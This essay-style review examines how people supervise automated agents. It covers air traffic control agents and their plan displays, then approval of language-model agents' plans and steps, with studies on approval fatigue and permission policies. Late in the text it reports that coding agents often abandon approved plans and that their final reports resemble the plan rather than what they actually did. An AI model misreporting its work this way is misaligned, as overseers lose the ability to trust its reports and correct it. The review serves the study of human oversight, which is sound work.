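An assessor who sees A turn early and stop at 330 has good reason to infer a plan. By Bayes' rule, an action is evidence of planning if a planner is more likely to take it than a non-planner. Early positioning is probably evidence of planning in human trainees, who would rarely do it without a reason in mind. It is weaker evidence in Hawk, because Hawk's developers wrote early positioning into its rules.

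The exam also gave the assessor little opportunity to tell the difference. Its criteria for planning include predicting how the traffic will develop, identifying conflicts and issuing clearances in good time, all of which an assessor can judge from a candidate's actions. Human trainees must record each aircraft and its clearances on flight strips and mark conflicts on them, which puts part of their thinking in writing. Carvell and colleagues left out these requirements for software because the simulator updates the strips automatically.

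The grade may be right. If good planning means handling traffic in a way that prepares for what comes next, Hawk became better at it. But the grade does not show that Hawk has a plan a supervisor could ask to see. To find out what would happen to A after 330, the supervisor would have to work it out from the rules and the traffic.

This can matter when the rules miss something. The agent Hawk baffled controllers by keeping an aircraft on assigned headings for too long. A complete plan for the detour would have included the return from the start, so an observer could have checked for it in advance.

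### Controllers think aloud

In 2026, Procter and colleagues published preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon manage a simulated sector. The researchers encouraged the controllers to say what they were thinking, especially about how well the displays helped them understand the agents.

The researchers chose the displays after talking to controllers. When an aircraft was selected, both agents' displays marked the "relevant aircraft", meaning other traffic that limited what the agent could do with the selected one. Both also had a running list of clearances. Falcon's display added lines showing its plans for the selected aircraft and any others it had optimised together with that aircraft, while Hawk's did not because Hawk had no such plans.

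Marking the relevant aircraft helped controllers find mistakes in Hawk's judgement. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft might catch up with it. The controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. Without the marking, the controllers might have noticed that Hawk was being cautious but would have had to guess why.

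The controllers saw a benefit in having Falcon's complete plan for each aircraft, but one explained that Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, and that "it is a lot to interpret". They found Hawk's behaviour easier to follow. This makes sense because Falcon optimises a group of aircraft together, so an observer may need to look at several paths to see why one of them bends.

Falcon differs from Hawk in its method, techniques and quality of control as well as its display, so comparing them doesn't show that controllers are better off without plans. Hawk might have been easier to follow because its screen showed less, because its rules are simple, or because it uses techniques that controllers know. To separate these explanations, researchers could show Falcon's traffic to some controllers with the planned paths and to others without them. Mallard would also be a useful comparison,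 because its plans are complete, like Falcon's, but consist of standard manoeuvres.

When an agent in the sessions failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft and then did the same thing again, one controller described building up "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it". Procter and colleagues conclude that even a safe agent that controllers easily understand can lose their trust if it does not meet their standards of good controlling.

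That loss of trust may well be a good result. Neither agent's safety was satisfactory in the 2025 exams, so displays that made controllers more confident in them could have done harm. Chen and colleagues argued in 2014 that a display that reveals an agent's weaknesses should lower trust in it. But controllers judge style as well as safety, so they may reject a sound plan because they dislike how unusual it is. The comments do not show how often this happened.

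The study also provides limited evidence about supervision. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part. The controllers watched and commented but were not responsible for the traffic, so none of them had to decide in time whether to intervene. The researchers also did not ask them to predict the next clearance, which would have tested whether the displays improved their understanding or only gave them more to comment on.

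### How controllers trust colleagues and tools

Controllers already have a lot of practice working with others whose plans they cannot see. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) examines how controllers do this, drawing on observations in two UK operations rooms and on interviews.

UK controllers work in groups called watches, whose members regularly share shifts. Controllers who know a colleague's style well may leave some agreements about an aircraft's handover unspoken and take shortcuts that save time and fuel. With an unfamiliar or newly qualified colleague, they tend to be more cautious and make their own intentions more explicit. They can still assume basic competence, because they trust the training and tests that every controller must pass.

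A new software agent is arguably like the unfamiliar colleague, which is a reason for it to show its plans in full at first. Controllers who came to know it well might later need to see less, but only if its behaviour stayed consistent, and a software update could suddenly change its style.

Controllers might give an agent that passes the NATS exam some of the basic trust they give a qualified colleague. But an exam for people doesn't need to test abilities that any trainee can be assumed to have, such as answering a question about what they are doing. Hawk's planning grade shows that software can meet some of the standards without those abilities.

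Controllers also learn how far to trust their tools. One controller in Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) recalled being nervous when an automatic conflict alert arrived, then learning to recognise the few situations where it was wrong. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt and are trained never to rely on tools alone. Another controller was interested in an agent that suggested clearances, "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea".

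However, standards can differ between groups of controllers. Procter and Rouncefield (2025) talked to 12 controllers and found that watches had their own ways of using tools and airspace. A plan that looks natural to one watch might therefore look odd to another. The instructors who graded the agents probably had more uniform expectations, since they all teach the same course.

Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways controllers might use an agent. The controller could run the sector and accept or reject the agent's suggestions, or the agent could run the sector while the controller supervised. Controllers who run the sector can compare each suggestion with their own plan, while those who supervise depend much more on understanding the agent's plan. Supervising controllers would also get less practice, although UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to stay qualified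 for their sector. Procter and Rouncefield suggest that rotating between roles and continuing some hands-on work could help.

### The claim that agents can explain their plans

Bluebird's researchers are also preparing an assurance case for the digital twin. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects an overall claim to smaller claims and the evidence for each. One of the smaller claims in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* is that the "AI agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity". The case sets out the evidence needed for this claim, which the researchers do not yet say they have established.

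The twin can explain a plan by drawing the intended path, marking where the agent expects to issue clearances, and circling the relevant aircraft. It can also use the plan to fill in flight strips like those controllers write by hand. An explanation could also give the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, for example that the agent would not have turned aircraft A if aircraft B had been 1,000 feet higher.

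The researchers recognise that an explanation has to suit the agent and the person. Some agents plan only the next instruction, while others plan an aircraft's whole flight through the sector. A controller watching live traffic would probably benefit from seeing which aircraft influenced a decision, but does not need to see every branch of a decision tree.

They expect people's assessments of the agents' planning to provide the evidence that explanations are valid. But a planning grade cannot be enough by itself, because an assessor found Hawk's planning satisfactory even though Hawk had no plan beyond the next clearance to explain.

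Researchers could test the accuracy of a displayed plan more directly by comparing the clearances it shows with those the agent later issues. They would have to allow for legitimate changes, because Mallard reconsiders its plans every few seconds and may have good reason to revise one. They could also test controllers' understanding more directly by pausing the simulation and asking what the agent will do next and what would make it do something else. Controllers might fail to understand even an accurate plan if it is too complicated, as Falcon's might be.

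The claim will be hardest to establish for an agent that learned by trial and error. Bluebird has one, a small neural network that takes in the positions of nearby aircraft and outputs a probability for each possible next action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study for people learning to write assurance cases, describes a hypothetical trial in which this agent advises a controller handling real traffic. A controller who supervises a trainee can ask "why did you do that?", and the case study raises the question of what the equivalent would be for this agent. It also warns that reading explanations takes attention away from monitoring the traffic.

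The network does not plan a path that a display could draw. A second network estimates how well things are likely to go from the current situation, and the case study suggests that controllers could use this estimate as a sign of the agent's confidence. A sudden fall in the estimate might prompt them to look more closely, but it would not show what the agent was going to do.

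## Approving a software agent's plan or each of its steps, 2025 to 2026

People with no training in supervising automation now supervise it whenever they use a software agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Some agents propose a plan for approval before they start, others ask for permission before each action, and some do both.

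### One approval for the plan or one for each step

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that does both. It browses the web, runs code and handles files, and a task goes roughly like this:

1. The user types a request. If it is unclear, the agent asks a question.
2. The agent writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language.
3. The user edits the list or asks for changes, then accepts it.
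4. The agent carries out the steps. The user can pause it at any time, and it asks for permission before high-stakes actions.

An agent that relies on step approval alone doesn't show the user its overall plan. It shows one action at a time, such as a command or an email, and waits for the user to allow or deny it. Plan approval and step approval are both at level five on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts only if the person approves, but a single approval covers much more when it is for a plan than for a step.

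Suppose a shop charged 30 customers twice in March. Its owner asks an agent to tell the customers affected by the March billing error that they will get a refund, and the agent takes this to mean everyone the shop billed in March. With step approval, the owner sees these requests:

| Request for permission | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|
| Open the customer list | The agent needs the addresses |
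| Select the customers billed in March | The error happened in March |
| Write an email about the refund | The wording is polite and correct |
| Send the email to 412 customers | The owner asked for an email |

The only clue is the number 412, and the owner has to think of comparing it with 30. The owner could spot the mistake before the agent did any work if a line of the plan read "email everyone billed in March", but not if it read "email the affected customers", which repeats the request without showing how the agent understood it.

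Step approval can catch mistakes in details that a plan leaves out. For example, the agent might correctly choose the 30 customers but put all their addresses in the "To" line, where each customer can see the others' addresses.

Mozannar and colleagues hoped that having the user and agent plan together would clear up ambiguous requests before the agent spent minutes or hours on them, and would let users add what they know, for example that only Microsoft's own website officially sells a certain charger. They also expected users who had seen the plan to be able to watch the agent less closely, which is safe only if the plan is a good guide to what the agent will do.

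### Six errands with a flawed assistant

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether taking part in planning helps. They assigned 248 people to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could approve or correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone used the agent for the same six simulated errands, chosen so that the agent's plan was correct for three and flawed for three.

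Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome. The figures for the 63 people who could not change anything show how little their trust depended on the agent's chances of success:

| Errand | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
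| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

(He and colleagues report how often trust matched the quality of the plan. For the flawed plans, the trust figures here are the remainder.)

By the researchers' measure, about half of all judgements were calibrated, and editing the plan did not increase that share. The measure is rather crude. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although that plan usually worked, and trust in the Japan plan as correct, although the agent then usually chose an unsuitable itinerary.

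The currency errand is the clearest case of unwarranted trust. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial. But the plan matched the request, and they could see the flaw only if they knew how the agent would carry it out. The 737-300 crew waiting to descend similarly needed to know what the system was waiting for.

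Being able to edit the plan raised the success rate on this errand from zero to only 10–13 per cent. On the alarm errand, where the plan was already correct, editing made success less likely. Approving individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent. Across all six errands, neither kind of involvement consistently improved results, and both added to people's mental workload.

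The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. Current agents would make fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are out of date. People may still be willing to trust a plausible plan, since a more reliable agent gives them less reason to look for flaws.

### When the questions matter more than the plan

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and other Microsoft researchers had 24 spreadsheet users complete one task with an agent that planned first and a similar task with an agent that started work at once. The tasks were personal, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. The planning agent asked questions, proposed a plan of up to seven steps, and could not change the spreadsheet until the user told it to go ahead.

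The finished spreadsheets were similar. People took longer on average with the planning agent (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8) but spent fewer turns correcting the result. They also preferred the planning agent on almost every question about creativity and collaboration.

Kumar and colleagues recorded when people stated each of their requirements:

| When the user stated it | With planning | Without planning |
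|---|---|---|
| In reply to the agent's question | 44% | Very rarely |
| After seeing the agent's changes to the spreadsheet | 14% | 41% |

Users answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 users changed its first plan. Only two edited the plan directly, although 14 praised the option. The questions therefore seem to have brought out what people wanted better than the plan did. A question such as "everyone billed in March, or only those charged twice?" would also have helped the shop owner more than a list of steps to approve.

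The experiment did not test whether people would notice a bad plan, because the researchers planted no errors and most of the choices were matters of taste. Users who did not change the plan may have read it carefully and agreed, or may hardly have read it.

### Permission requests that people stop reading

Programmers who use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can see many permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

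According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands are probably safe. The company therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

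The decline is consistent with fatigue, but it may also partly reflect who reached the fiftieth request, because people who approve everything quickly get through more requests. The testers may have cared less about damage because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, such a low refusal rate suggests that asking people to approve every action gives little protection once they have seen many requests.

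The same article reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of the requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more critically. That may be right, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. If users objected independently to 3 per cent of steps, they would object to at least one step in 39 per cent of 16-step plans:

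1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

Users can also reject a plan just to ask for something different, so the figure does not show how many rejected plans were wrong or how many wrong plans users accepted.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring.

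Closer monitoring could plausibly explain the increase in interruptions, since 32 per cent of them supplied missing technical context or a correction. But people who have switched off approvals can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if these people monitored no more closely. Another 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without understanding its plan.

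In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. People who keep that setting no longer approve routine steps, so their understanding of the work depends more on the plan, the agent's questions and its final report.

### Rules set in advance

People can also set general rules beforehand to reduce the number of approval requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with other arrangements in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

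| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 10.9 | About 40% |

People who set rules were the least protected, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan cannot say why they approved so many. Yan recruited extra participants for this group only, after the initial random assignment.

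Fatigue does not explain the differences well. People who saw 10 requests blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who saw 18, although a programmer may face far more than 18 in a day. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Of the people asked about every action, 88 per cent allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the call even though they had not requested it.

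### Connecting a step to what came before

When an agent asks for permission, it could also explain how the step fits into the rest of the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The user can see that the action is forbidden only by connecting it with the earlier copying step and the original instruction.

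Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the approval screen, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Approved forbidden actions | Approved legitimate actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
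| The same facts, with a summary of the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, according to the summary, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Nothing in the summary indicated that this was forbidden, so people still had to judge for themselves whether it was allowed.

The last two screens contained the same facts, which makes this one of the few experiments to separate the arrangement of information from its amount. The summary appeared to reduce forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the evidence is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people made 7 forbidden approvals out of 30 with the log and the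 same number with the summary.

People probably checked the requests more carefully than they would in ordinary use, because every second request was a violation. The summary explained how the agent had reached the current step but not what it would do next, so the experiment did not compare approving each step with approving a plan.

### Why an approved plan may not predict behaviour

An agent may discover while it works that its plan will not do. A programmer's agent might plan to change one file, open it, and find that the fault is somewhere else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how often this happens in records of real coding sessions. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents never carried out 27.7 per cent of their stated steps on average. The researchers also measured changes of order:

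divergence = 1 − (planned steps carried out in the planned order / all planned steps)

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but runs the test before editing, the longest sequence it followed in the planned order has two of the three steps. The divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, close to the average of 0.36.

These figures are approximate. The researchers sorted steps into six broad types, so an agent that edited the wrong file still counted as following its plan. But a language model extracted the plans, and a manual check found that about a fifth of the extracted steps were not in the text, which could make agents look less faithful than they were. Many of the plans were remarks the agent made as it worked, not plans a user had approved, and agents may follow approved plans more closely.

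Leaving the plan did not seem to make the work worse, since developers were no more likely to change an agent's code when the agent had diverged further from its plan. Often the change of plan was presumably sensible, as when Mallard revises its plans for air traffic. But a user who approved the original plan needs to know about the change, and the agent's final report may not mention it. On average, these reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done.

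A stated plan may also not determine the agent's actions, even if the agent never announces a change. A language model generates the plan as text, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. In He and colleagues' and Kumar and colleagues' systems, the agent received the plan as input when it acted, so the plan could influence its actions. But the trip to Japan shows that an agent can take a wrong action even with a correct plan.

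One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval again at sensible points during the task. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points reduced the time to complete a task by about 14 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Those results concern speed and preference, not understanding. Kumar and colleagues' planning agent could also pause after any step to let the user inspect the spreadsheet, but only six of the 24 participants used this option.

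### What carries over from cockpits and control rooms

Users of agents can behave much like the 747 pilots who looked at mode labels without working out what they meant. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but did not obtain the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied a lot.

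Better displays can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) found that people missed errors when the display listed and summarised an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. Confidence is a poor measure of how well a display works, as were the trust ratings in the earlier experiments with unmanned vehicles.

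Some permission requests show a command but not its effect. They have the same problem as the MD-11's PITCH and IDLE labels, which were accurate but unhelpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports of uninformative requests. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

People approving a software agent's actions mostly do not face the time pressure that pilots do, because the agent waits for their approval. Many of its mistakes can also be undone. Anthropic estimated in its February study that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, although it used its own model to classify them. A user who misses a dangerous command therefore often had time to read it properly, so giving people more time may help less than it would in a cockpit.

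Users of agents also lack the shared training that let controllers notice when Hawk kept an aircraft on assigned headings for too long, though some know the task well enough to notice similar problems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found firm evidence of success in 15 per cent of sessions with novices at the task and 28 to 33 per cent of sessions with people who had at least intermediate knowledge. A model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so the link may partly reflect how experts write.

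In that analysis, users also made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, while the agent made about 80 per cent of decisions about how to carry them out. These users resemble pilots who enter a route more than controllers who watch software manage a sector, because they set the goal themselves and can recognise a plan that does not fit it. But they are less able than pilots to predict how the agent will carry out the plan. A pilot can learn what makes a flight management system begin a descent, because it applies the same rules on every flight, whereas a language model may handle the same request differently the next time.
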